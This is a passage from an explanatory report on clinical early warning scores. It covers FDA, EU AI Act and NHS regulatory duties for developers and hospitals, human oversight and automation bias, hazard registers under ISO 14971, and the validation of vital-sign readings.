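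Even the usual measures can hide the effect of breathing rates entered out of habit. If these rates pull one in ten of the example hospital's alerts below the threshold, for sick and stable patients alike, monthly alerts drop from 610 to 549 and correct alerts from 120 to 108. The positive predictive value is still about 20%, so the alerts seem as reliable to the nurses as before, and there are fewer of them. But sensitivity falls from 60% to 54%. The hospital would find the 12 additional missed patients only by checking which deteriorations had no alert.

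## What regulators require of developers and hospitals

The rules for an early warning score depend on what the software is for. A statement of intended use sets out which patients the score covers, who receives it, what they should do in response, and how fast. For the example hospital, the statement might cover non-pregnant adults on general wards and specify that the ward nurse should examine the patient within 15 minutes of an alert.

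The same formula can fall under different rules depending on what staff do with its output and how quickly they must act. If the software sent no alerts and only gave ward managers a list each morning of patients who might need a longer stay, nobody would have to act on it within minutes, and American regulators might not treat it as a medical device. A hospital that bought this version and connected it to nurses' phones would be using it for something the developer had never tested. Similarly, if the statement leaves out pregnant women, the hospital has to keep the score off its maternity ward or find its own evidence that it works there.

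### United States: when a score is a medical device

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Software must meet four criteria to qualify, and if it fails any of them it remains a device that the FDA oversees. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version, gives the agency's current interpretation. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) dates the revision to 6 January, and the FDA reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The wording and examples discussed here come from *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the corrected version by the consultancy Innolitics. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows how the agency expects to apply the law.

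**Images, signals and patterns.** Exempt software must not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a measuring system. The FDA takes "pattern" to mean repeated or sequential measurements. A monitor's continuous stream is a pattern, but routine vital signs taken at separate encounters generally are not. Ward observations fall between the two, and the FDA acknowledges a continuum. Its examples of patterns include hourly oxygen saturation and heart rate readings from the patient's record, and a series of tests over 24 hours for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. eCARTv5 uses the highest breathing rate of the past day, so it probably analyses a pattern even where nurses take observations every four hours.

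**Medical information.** The software must work on the kind of information clinicians use in caring for a patient. A single blood pressure of 120/80 mmHg from a legally marketed device qualifies, but frequent sampling of the same measurement does not. A score that fails the requirement on patterns therefore tends to fail this one too.

**Recommendations.** Exempt software may offer a clinician options but may not issue a specific diagnosis or directive. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided it meets the other criteria. This policy does not extend to urgent predictions. It covers software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not software that predicts such an event in the next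 24 hours. It also covers software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but not software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care.

**Independent review.** A clinician must be able to check the basis for a recommendation and not rely primarily on the software. The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail this test because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check. It adds that urgency worsens automation bias, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or fail to act when nothing prompts them.

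For deterioration alerts, the last criterion is usually decisive. A program that adds up NEWS2 points from one set of typed observations might meet the criterion on patterns, since it uses a single reading of each vital sign. But a total of 7 calls for an immediate response, so software that sends that alert supports a time-critical decision. The FDA's closest example is software that analyses hourly oximetry and heart rate readings to find signs of deterioration and alert a clinician. The agency classes it as a device and cites all four criteria.

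By the same reasoning, the Epic Deterioration Index and eCARTv5, which forecast only hours ahead, both appear to be devices when a hospital uses them to call staff to the bedside. The guidance names no commercial score, so this is an inference from its examples, and it does not establish which products the FDA has cleared. The FDA clears a particular product when it finds that product substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A published accuracy study does not replace clearance, and software is not exempt just because its vendor says it "supports clinical judgement".

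A hospital can check whether its system is cleared by asking the vendor for the clearance number and looking it up in the FDA's public database. It should then compare the cleared intended use with its own. Clearance of a score for adults on general wards would not cover the same score in a maternity unit. If the vendor has no clearance, the hospital should ask for a written explanation, criterion by criterion, of why the system doesn't need it, and have someone other than the vendor read it.

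The FDA's recommendations on independent review are also useful when buying a score that is a device. They ask developers to describe in plain language:

- the intended users and patients;
- the inputs, how staff should obtain them, and how good the data must be;
- the method, and the patients whose records the developer used;
- the results of validation studies, including groups in which performance was untested or varied widely;
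- for each patient, any input that was missing, corrupted or unexpected.

Several of the errors in the previous section would be easier to catch if the screen showed the last item. A nurse who sees "breathing rate: no value since 04:00" next to a reassuring score has a reason to go and count the patient's breaths.

### European Union: the AI Act and device law

In the European Union, a machine-learned score can fall under two laws. The Medical Device Regulation governs whether the developer may sell it for a medical purpose. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk.

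A medical AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to check products before sale. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, devices in classes IIa, IIb and III meet these conditions, while most of those in class I, the lowest-risk class, do not (MDCG, 2025). Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or above, so a deterioration score will normally be high-risk. Bird & Bird's *Navigating the interplay of MDR and AIA* also puts most AI devices in class IIa or above.

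The AI Act probably doesn't cover software that calculates NEWS2. The Act's recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules people have written, and NEWS2's points table is a set of such rules. The software may still be a medical device.

The Act calls the developer the provider and the hospital the deployer. Under Article 9, the provider must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and repeat both steps throughout the system's life (the next section describes such a procedure). The provider can do this as part of the risk management that device law already requires.

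Article 14 covers human oversight. As European Commission's *Article 14* sets it out, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or override the output in any particular case;
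- stop the system safely.

Overriding works well against false alarms but does little about the example hospital's 80 missed deteriorations a month, because they trigger no alert. For those patients, oversight has to come from routine observations, a nurse's worry, or a regular review of deteriorations that the system did not flag. A developer could satisfy the requirement's wording with a dismiss button and a training slide on automation bias without addressing this larger problem.

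Legal scholars have criticised the emphasis on awareness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. On a ward, context includes how many patients each nurse has and how many earlier alerts were false, neither of which the developer controls.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, such as hospitals, to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior nurse without authority to call the rapid response team would not meet this requirement. The hospital must also ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them. It controls much of the data because it chooses the oximeters, decides which field in the record feeds which input, and trains the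 staff who count breaths.

Once the system is in use, the hospital must monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider. To meet these duties, the hospital needs someone who looks for missed cases and can get the system switched off.

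### Which European dates apply

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI package. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates, including 2 August 2028 for AI systems under device law. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) gives the same date for these systems.

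| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Developers and hospitals must support AI literacy among staff who use AI systems; the Omnibus has since softened this duty |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that some AI Act duties can be limited |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act |
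| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI systems that are medical devices or their safety components |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those already on the market |

The December 2027 date may matter to emergency departments. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so a vital-sign score offered for sorting new arrivals could fall into both categories. Under the Omnibus, such a product follows the assessment procedure in device law. The Omnibus gives no separate date for products in both categories, so a cautious developer would plan for the earlier date.

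A developer that lawfully puts one unit of a model on the market before the high-risk duties begin can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. A private hospital could therefore install a score in 2029 that is exempt from those duties, though medical device law would still apply to it.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where few of its provisions apply directly, which would have freed device makers from most of these duties. The Council and Parliament rejected the move in May 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, and in the final text only machinery moved. Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, stresses in its statement *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that device makers will still face one integrated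 assessment rather than two.

According to MDCG's table, a device that a hospital makes for its own use under the in-house exemption in device law is not high-risk under the AI Act. No notified body checks the hospital's work, but the exemption has its own conditions. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the Act. Refitting a score's weights to local records could count as such a modification.

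The same article applies to anyone who adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use, such as by building a ward triage tool on a chat assistant. The original developer must normally help the new provider with documentation and known failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A hospital should read the chat assistant's terms before starting, because it could take on a developer's legal duties without access to the original developer's information.

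### England: two safety cases

England's separate rules for health software apply whether or not the software uses AI. NHS standard DCB0129 covers the manufacturer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that puts it into use. Both have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. A hospital running NEWS2 in its electronic record therefore has safety duties even though the score is a simple sum.

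The two standards require much the same work, one from developers and the other from hospitals. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, who has to approve the safety documents. It must keep a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could contribute to harm, the controls for each, and the risk that remains. It must also write a clinical safety case report, which sets out the evidence and reasoning that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

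A busy nurse may enter a breathing rate of 18 without counting. The manufacturer can foresee that a wrong entry lowers the score, log the hazard, and design a control, such as a prompt when the same value appears several times in a row. But it cannot know how often this happens on a given ward. The hospital has to find that out, add the local causes to its own hazard log, and decide whether the prompt is enough. It therefore has to write its own safety case as well as file the manufacturer's.

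Device law applies as well. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK, including software with a medical purpose, under regulations that date from 2002. It is now revising the requirements that products must meet before sale. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the agency surveyed industry and others on draft amending regulations until 19 June 2026. The digest describes a general move toward more flexible oversight over a product's whole life, with more weight on monitoring after sale. Developers must meet the existing regulations until new ones take effect, and the hospital still needs its own safety case even when they do.

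### How much to leave to hospitals

All three systems leave hospitals a lot of discretion, and people disagree about whether they should leave more. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, said that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute and held back useful software. The FDA's commissioner presented the 2026 revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency made the change without asking for public comment, which they consider unusual for changes that are more than minor.

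European lawmakers have also loosened some requirements. The Omnibus, citing a heavier compliance burden than expected, replaces a planned compulsory template for monitoring products after sale with a voluntary one, so that each developer can design its own plan. Article 26 likewise leaves hospitals free to organise their own staff and resources for oversight.

Differences between wards are a better argument for flexibility than paperwork is, because much of what makes an alert safe is local. The same software at the same threshold has a lower positive predictive value on wards where fewer patients deteriorate. A regulator cannot know how many alerts the night staff can answer, or whether the rapid response team is ten minutes away. A single national threshold for every machine-learned score would be wrong for many hospitals.

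The reply is that many hospitals lack the staff and data to use this freedom well. Simple arithmetic supports the point about data. The example hospital has 200 deteriorations a month, so a sensitivity of 60% measured over one month has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. A hospital a tenth of the size has 20 a month, so its margin is about 21 points, and the same measurement would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from 39% to 81%. Reducing the margin to 6 points takes about 256 deteriorations, which the larger hospital records in under six weeks and the smaller one in about 13 months.

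In the previous section, breathing rates entered out of habit lowered sensitivity by six points. The small hospital might not notice a drop of that size for over a year, and it is even less likely to be able to check whether the score misses more patients with darker skin. Staff time is a problem for the larger hospital too. If a clinician spends half an hour on each of the 80 deteriorations it misses each month, the review takes 40 hours, not including time spent on false alarms.

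There is a good case for local control of thresholds, staffing and the response to an alert, but a weak one for local control of whether a score ranks patients correctly, because even a conscientious small hospital cannot determine that alone. Developers should have to provide that evidence, and hospitals that use the same product could pool their counts.

The FDA's revision shifts this balance less than the commissioner's language suggests. It allows leeway for slower decisions, but by the agency's own examples a deterioration alert is still a device. In Europe, the Parliament's public health committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both the AI Act and device law while keeping rules for hospitals on documentation and human oversight of high-risk devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. This is a committee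 position on a wider reform, not yet law. It would spare developers some duplicated work, but a small hospital would still have to find the analyst and the clinical hours.

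## Matching a control to each risk

A hospital that keeps a hazard log needs a consistent way to decide which dangers to record and what to do about each. *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (ISO 14971, 2019) gives device manufacturers a procedure for this. Others involved in a device's life cycle may also use it, so a hospital can apply it to its own wards.

In June 2026 ISO published a companion guide for machine learning, ISO/TS 24971-2. The guide excludes large language models and generative AI (ISO, 2026), so a hospital that builds a ward tool on a chat assistant cannot rely on it. The recommendations below come from the guide's final draft from February, *Medical devices* (European Committee for Standardization [CEN], 2026).

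### From hazard to harm

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as vital signs that are hours out of date. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes someone to the hazard, for example when a patient gets worse while the software is still scoring the old readings. Harm is the injury that may follow, such as kidney failure from delayed treatment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A control is a measure that reduces the risk, and residual risk is what remains after the control is in place.

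Many hazardous situations end without injury, perhaps because a nurse notices the change at the next round. To allow for this, van Vroonhoven (2022), in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, splits the probability of harm into two factors:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. A hospital can often estimate P1 from its records, but estimating P2 usually requires clinical judgement. Van Vroonhoven also recommends assessing milder harms as well as the worst case, because a mild harm can be common enough to pose the larger risk. For example, a delay of a few hours may rarely kill a patient but often lengthen a hospital stay.

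Under this procedure, the hospital states the intended use, lists the hazards and the situations they can lead to, and estimates the risk of each. It compares each estimate with its criteria for acceptable risk. Where a risk is too high, it adds a control, verifies that the control is in place and works, and estimates the risk again. If no practicable control reduces the risk enough, the hospital can weigh the remaining risk against the benefit, narrow the intended use (for example, by not using the score on the maternity ward), or decide not to use the system.

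ISO 14971 requires objective criteria for accepting risk but doesn't set an acceptable level. A grid of severity against probability can help, though van Vroonhoven warns that it is not enough alone, because regulations and other standards also count. The example hospital might decide that, after controls, no single hazard may expose more than one deteriorating patient a month. It should record this limit before calculating the exposure, so that nobody can choose a limit to suit the result.

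Finally, the hospital has to consider all the residual risks together. If seven hazards each exposed 0.6 patients a month, each hazard would meet that criterion, but together they would expose about 50 patients a year, assuming no patient was exposed to more than one. CEN adds that the total should include silent failures, in which the software fails without alerting the user.

### Where clinician review ranks

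ISO 14971 ranks controls by preference, with safer design first, then protective measures, then safety information and training. Van Vroonhoven gives an example of each from physical devices: a surface without sharp edges, a cover that prevents electric shock, and a high-voltage warning.

For machine learning, CEN counts data entry fields that accept only realistic values as safe design. Its protective measures include alarms, precautions against losing a server connection, and human oversight with a means of intervening. It counts on-screen guidance, training, and the plan for handing control to the user as information.

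Nurses may enter breathing rates out of habit rather than measuring them. Using a sensor to measure the rate automatically is a change of design. A prompt after several identical entries is a protective measure, and it works only if the nurse responds. Training is information, and its effect fades as people forget or leave. The sensor is the preferred option, but the hospital still has to check it for faults because it can count an arm movement as a breath.

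Clinician review belongs in the middle of this order, as a protective measure, provided the clinician has the time and authority to act on what they find. An on-screen instruction for staff to use their own judgement counts only as information. CEN suggests usability testing to verify that people can intervene in practice.

Clinician review of alerts does not control every hazard, even though it is easy to list against each one. It misses patients who trigger no alert, and it can become less effective as staff come to trust the system. ISO's *Medical devices*, an August 2025 draft of the same guide, warns that a high level of autonomy can reduce users' situational awareness and their ability to intervene, and it lists over-trust among the residual risks to evaluate. An early warning score has low autonomy because it does not treat patients, but staff can still rely on it too much.

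### Finding the hazards

Hospitals seem to have few published safety analyses of ward deterioration scores to copy, and the closest examples concern other software. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, examined the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They first defined four clinical hazards in sepsis resuscitation. A hospital can also start by listing how patients might be harmed, before it looks for faults in the software. Its list will differ because an early warning score does not recommend treatment, and any harm it causes comes mostly from delayed care.

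*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* is a study protocol, so it has no results. The researchers planned to analyse the hazards and build a safety argument from them, then turn the clinical system's safety requirements into specific ones for the AI and its user interface. They would test the result in simulation, measuring users' workload and how quickly they recognised a problem and acted on it.

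A developer can try to show that the AI function has desirable properties, such as robustness, and argue that these make it safe. According to *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, this approach does not fully address how clinicians and AI interact. The developer can instead begin with a hazard analysis of the whole system. One established method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a process step by step and asks what would happen if each step gave nothing, too much, too little, or the right thing too late. For the step "readings reach the software", the team would identify an outage if nothing arrives and stale data if readings arrive too late.

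The register below takes one hazard at a time to show where oversight should go. Grading the whole system by its accuracy would be quicker, but it would set only the amount of oversight. *Metrics Driven Human Oversight Framework for AI Systems* (2026), a concept paper without peer review, proposes this kind of grading, with periodic monitoring for systems with good figures and final human authority over decisions for those with poor ones. The example hospital's sensitivity of 60% would probably put its system in the second group.

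### A register for the example hospital

The register has seven rows. Later sections explain how the controls work.

| Risk | Cause | Harm | Control | Owner | Test of the control | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely high oxygen reading | Oximeter bias, often in darker skin | Low oxygen goes untreated | Choose devices with good evidence across skin tones; take a blood gas sample when the reading and the patient disagree | Head of medical equipment | Compare oximeter and arterial readings by measured skin tone | Low oxygen in a patient with no other signs |
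| Stale data | Late entry or a missed round | Treatment starts late | Age limit on readings, with a request for a new set | Ward manager | Submit test records with old times; count new sets that arrive on time | New set comes late, or a nurse retypes old values |
| Deterioration below the threshold | Score too low for a patient who is getting worse | Treatment starts late because no alert arrives | Routine observations; any member of staff may call for help whatever the score | Lead doctor for deteriorating patients | Review deteriorations without an alert; count earlier calls for help | Sudden collapse, or signs that nobody notices |
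| Too many false alerts | Low threshold and a rare event | Staff answer correct alerts slowly; other patients wait | Threshold that matches the staff available | Chief nurse | Time the response to alerts on the busiest shifts | Surges in alerts on short-staffed nights |
| Clinician follows a wrong score | Automation bias | Patient misses needed treatment or gets unnecessary treatment | Clinician records a judgement before seeing the score | Medical director | Run simulated cases with deliberately wrong scores | Clinician changes a correct judgement to match the score |
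| Drift | Patients, devices or care change | Missed deteriorations increase unnoticed | Regular accuracy checks, with a limit that triggers action | Head of clinical data | Add a known change to old data and see how soon the check detects it | Slow changes, and changes in small groups |
| System outage | Server, network or software fault | Staff mistake the absence of alerts for good news | Visible "not scoring" warning; NEWS2 on paper | Head of IT | Switch off a test system and time the change to paper | Patients who worsen before the warning appears |

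The owner of each row in the log is a post rather than a department, and the person in that post should be able to change whatever has gone wrong. A ward manager, for example, can rearrange observation rounds but cannot replace the hospital's oximeters. The clinical safety officer approves the whole log but does not own every row.

The rows also affect one another. The third and fourth both depend on the alert threshold, since lowering it reduces missed deteriorations but increases false alerts. The control for wrong scores requires extra work from the clinician at every alert, so it gets harder to sustain as alerts increase.

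Each test must be able to show that a control doesn't work. An audit showing that all nurses attended a training session verifies only that the session took place. CEN recommends synthetic records as one way to test a control, because the tester knows what is wrong with them. To look for bias, a tester can also submit a patient's record twice, changing only the age or sex, and compare the results. A difference is not always an error, since age and sex can affect the actual risk. If the planned response to drift is to restore an earlier version of the software, CEN advises rehearsing this and checking that it introduces no new risks.

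### Stale data in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the software uses outdated readings on 3% of the example hospital's 10,000 patient-days a month, or 300. If 2% of those precede a deterioration, the same share as in the whole hospital, then 6 patients a month are getting worse while the software scores old data.

The hospital introduces a check that flags all 300 outdated sets and prompts the nurse to take new readings. In 90% of cases, the new set arrives in time. The number of exposed patients falls from 6 a month to 0.6, or about one every seven weeks. Nurses have to take 300 repeat measurements a month, about ten a day across the hospital.

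| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-days with outdated readings | 300 | 30 |
| Of these, followed by deterioration | 6 | 0.6 |
| Repeat measurements | 0 | 300 |

The result meets the hospital's criterion of no more than one exposed patient a month, but the check would prevent fewer than 5.4 injuries a month. Even with fresh readings, the system flags only about 60% of deteriorations, so the check would restore an alert for roughly 3.2 of the 5.4 patients. If one missing alert in ten leads to serious harm, the restored alerts would prevent about 0.3 serious harms a month, or four a year. At five minutes per set, repeat readings would take nurses 25 hours a month, or nearly 80 hours for each serious harm prevented. The benefit may be larger, because a nurse at the bedside can notice something the score would have missed.

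The assumption that 2% of the outdated sets precede a deterioration needs the most scrutiny. Nurses may fall behind because a ward is full of sick patients, and outdated readings would then be more dangerous than average. If the figure were 4%, the same 300 repeats would protect twice as many patients.

The check also creates a risk. A nurse short of time can clear the request by typing the old values again. The record then has a new timestamp and the software treats the old readings as new, so the patient is worse off than if the screen had just shown how old the readings were. The hospital can look for this by counting repeat sets of readings that exactly match the previous set.

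Connected monitors would rank higher as a control because they send readings immediately, which removes the delay between measuring and typing. They would not help when nobody has taken the readings. A hospital can tell whether the monitors are worth buying if it knows how many of its 300 outdated sets of readings come from late typing and how many from missed rounds.

### Why success rates do not simply multiply

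Suppose a software check and a clinician's review each catch 90% of measurement errors when the hospital tests them separately. Of 1,000 errors, the software misses 100. If the clinician catches 90 of those, 10 errors remain, or 1%. This is correct only if the clinician is as good at catching the errors that got past the software as at catching errors in general. The full relation is:

share that both miss = share that the software misses × share of those that the clinician also misses

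An oximeter might show 95% for a patient whose true saturation is 88%. The software accepts the reading because 95% is plausible, and the clinician sees the same number and agrees that the patient's oxygen is fine. If all 100 of the software's misses were like this, the clinician would catch none of them, and 10% of errors would remain instead of the calculated 1%.

Even a partial overlap greatly increases the number of missed cases. If 20 of the software's 100 misses have a cause that also misleads the clinician, the clinician misses those 20 and 8 of the other 80. The total is 28, nearly three times the 10 that simple multiplication gives.

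A reviewer is independent when they have evidence that the software did not receive. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid losses that the electronic record cannot capture. Software might recommend more fluid while the clinician can see that the patient already has too much. In the oximeter example, a blood gas sample would provide independent evidence, and counting the patient's breaths for a full minute might too, but a second doctor reading the same screen from an office would not.

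Controls can also fail together because they depend on the same staff. On a short-staffed night, nurses take readings late, skip the repeat sets and answer alerts slowly. Van Vroonhoven warns that a single control covering two otherwise independent risks could be unacceptable. The repeat set may be an example, because it replaces stale readings and gives the nurse a chance to correct a typing error. If nurses skip it, both the stale readings and any typing errors remain.

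A hospital can measure how often the software and the clinicians miss the same errors by collecting errors the software missed and counting how many the clinicians caught. Without that count, it is safer to assume that the two together catch no more errors than the better one does alone.

### What justifies a control

Whether a control is justified depends on how much harm it averts, how good the evidence is that it works, how much work it creates, and what new risk it introduces. The hazard log should record all four, because a control that looks strong on one may be poor on the others.

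For example, the hospital might require a second clinician to approve every alert before anyone acts on it. With 610 alerts a month and ten minutes for each, this would take about 100 hours a month. It could spare some patients unnecessary treatment after the 490 false alerts, but it would delay care after the 120 correct ones and would not help with the 80 deteriorations that trigger no alert. The review also would not be independent if the second clinician looked only at the screen. The stale-data check is a better use of staff time because it takes a quarter as long and addresses errors that can hide a sick patient.

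A hospital can reasonably adopt a control before its benefit is proven if the control takes staff almost no effort and is easy to undo. Showing the age of each reading beside the score is one example. But the hospital should not lower its estimate of the residual risk until a test supports doing so. Otherwise the log fills with easy measures whose effects are only assumed, and the total risk appears to fall while patients are no safer.

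### Are the probabilities only guesses?

One objection to this arithmetic is that software does not wear out at a steady rate as a battery does. A fault in the code produces the same error whenever the triggering input appears, and no one can say how often an unknown fault will cause errors. On this view, a figure such as 0.6 patients a month is a guess, even though it looks like a measurement.

When nobody can estimate the probability of harm, CEN's approach is to judge the risk by the severity of the possible harm alone. This prevents a team from dismissing a dangerous fault as unlikely. It is less useful for setting priorities, because almost every risk in the register could lead to a death and all seven would rank about the same.

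A stronger reply is that many of the uncertain quantities are things a hospital can measure, rather than properties of the code. Examples include how old the readings are, how long staff take to answer an alert and how often the network fails. The hospital can collect many of these figures during silent running, when the system scores live data without showing the results to clinical staff. An early guess in the log is then a placeholder that the owner must replace by a set date.

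Trying several values also shows which guesses matter. If outdated readings affected 1% of patient-days instead of 3%, the hospital would have 2 exposed patients and 100 repeats a month. At 9%, it would have 18 exposed patients and 900 repeats. In every case, nurses would take about 56 repeats for each patient they protect, because the number of repeats rises in proportion to the number of patients protected. But the ratio depends on the share of outdated sets that precede a deterioration, so the hospital should measure that first.

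The objection still holds for faults that nobody has seen yet, such as an update that sends a reading to the wrong field. If such faults occur at random and the hospital has had none in 24 months, the true rate could still be as high as one every eight months, at the 95% confidence level. For these faults, the hospital should choose controls by severity, whatever the estimated probability, and focus on detecting failures quickly and being able to switch the system off.

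## Checking the measurements before they are scored

A hospital can stop some wrong readings from affecting a score by using validation rules, which are tests that software applies to each reading as it arrives. These rules catch only errors that are detectable from the data, such as a temperature no human could have. If a nurse enters a breathing rate of 18 without counting, the reading will usually pass every test.

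Innolitics' *K241479* (2025) reports that US rules for one class of cardiovascular monitoring device require the developer to specify acceptable quality checks on incoming sensor data. A hospital can ask the vendor of any early warning score for the same specification, then add rules for its own wards.

### What the rules look for

The first check confirms which patient a reading belongs to. *SEND* (Wong, Bonnici and colleagues, 2015) describes the charting system that Oxford's hospitals built. A nurse scans their own badge and then a barcode on the patient's wristband before entering any observations. The wristband has a second barcode as a fallback, and the scanner sits on the same stand as the monitor so that nobody has to fetch it. Staff had entered 21,316 sets of observations on three wards, but the researchers don't report how many wrong-patient entries the scan prevented.

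A second rule sets a possible range for each vital sign. An oxygen saturation of 105%, for example, must be an error. Skyttberg, Chen and Koch (2018), in *Man vs machine in emergency medicine*, followed 200 measurements in a Stockholm emergency department and found that 95% of the hand-typed entries were correct, but the typed temperatures were off by almost 3 °C on average. A few very large errors must have produced that average, and a range check would probably have caught them.

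Range checks also catch some unit errors. A body temperature of 101.1 is impossible in Celsius but is an ordinary fever in Fahrenheit (38.4 °C). The software should not guess the unit and convert the value, because a nurse may have typed a pulse or systolic pressure into the temperature field. It is safer for each device to send the unit with the value. Published rates of wrong-unit and wrong-patient entries on wards are hard to find, so the case for these rules is based on how serious the errors are.

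Some errors appear only when the software compares two values. Systolic pressure, for example, must be higher than diastolic. The pulse rate from an oximeter should roughly match the heart rate from chest electrodes, and if it doesn't, the oximeter's saturation reading is doubtful too. It is hard to decide how large a difference to allow. *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* (Pham, Tachinardi and colleagues, 2026) compared charted values with a continuous monitor's record for 27 children on ventilators. Heart rates differed by a median of 11.4 beats a minute, and once by 87. Some of the difference is real change between the two moments of measurement, so a rule that allowed only 10 beats would often flag readings on such a unit. Two correct values can also disagree, because in some irregular heart rhythms the weaker beats don't produce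 a detectable pulse at the finger.

A jump rule compares a reading with the patient's previous one. The 34.8 °C entered by mistake in an earlier example is a possible temperature, but a fall of more than 3 °C in four hours is unlikely. Sudden bleeding can change the pulse and blood pressure just as abruptly, so a reading that fails the rule is a reason to look at the patient rather than proof of a mistake.

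The maximum age of a reading should depend on how often the patient's observations are due. *Impact of using data from electronic protocols in nursing performance management* describes a hospital where observations are due every 30 minutes to 12 hours, depending on the patient's score. Ward devices show an amber clock when a set of observations is due and a red one when it is late by 30% of the interval. On a four-hour schedule, the clock turns red 5 hours and 12 minutes after the last set.

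An age rule depends on an accurate recorded time. In that hospital, the software timestamps a set of vital signs when the nurse finishes entering it, so measurements written on paper an hour earlier look new. Times that nurses copy by hand are also unreliable. *Lost in Transcription* examined bedside charts of blood glucose, which is not one of the six vital signs, and found that 80% of the values but only 57% of the times were accurate. The record should include both the time of measurement and the time of entry.

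Finally, the software needs a rule for missing values. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* reports that SEND accepts incomplete sets of observations, while another charting system, VitalPAC, discourages them. Requiring every value keeps the score complete, but a hurried nurse may be tempted to make up a breathing rate. A "not measured" button with a list of reasons lets the nurse record the gap honestly.

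### What to do when a reading fails

The software can block the score, ask staff to repeat the measurement, or show the score with a warning. Blocking suits readings that cannot be right or may belong to another patient, but it should never hold back an alert that the other readings already justify. For example, if a patient's temperature reading is unusable but their other vital signs score 7 on NEWS2, the true total is at least 7 because no item carries negative points, and the emergency alert should go out at once.

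Repeating a measurement takes a nurse a few minutes and is appropriate when the reading could be true. A warning takes the least time but is the easiest to ignore. The FDA advises developers to avoid information overload and put the most decision-relevant information first, which is a good reason to reserve warnings for problems that could change the response.

eCARTv5 puts a person in front of the score. Its FDA clearance summary from June 2024, which Innolitics reproduces, says that the software does not use readings streaming from a monitor until a health professional confirms them. A nurse who sees the patient shivering can reject a false low saturation. The drawback is delay. A real fall at 3:00 stays out of the score until somebody confirms it, and until then the ward depends on the monitor's own alarm.

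### Extreme readings

An oxygen saturation of 60% may come from a loose probe or a dying patient, and staff can't tell which from the number alone. Researchers often delete such values. For *Missing data imputation techniques for wireless continuous vital signs monitoring* (2023), van Rossum, Alves da Silva and colleagues recorded vital signs every minute from 52 surgical patients on a Dutch ward and removed saturations below 70%, heart rates below 30 or above 200, and breathing rates below 5 or above 50. This was reasonable for a study of how to fill gaps, and outliers made up only 0.2% of the missing data, but a hospital that used the same filter in live scoring could delete the readings of its sickest patients.

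Suppose a hospital gets 50 oxygen saturation readings below 70% in a month, 48 from loose probes or cold fingers and 2 from patients in danger. Deleting these readings automatically would be right 96% of the time, but it would discard the two real ones. Checking all 50 at the bedside would find both patients, who might otherwise die, and would take 100 minutes a month at two minutes per check.

The nurse should look at the patient first, then move the probe to a warm finger or try another device. If the patient looks ill, the nurse should call for help before taking the second reading. Both values should stay in the record so that a later reviewer can see what happened.

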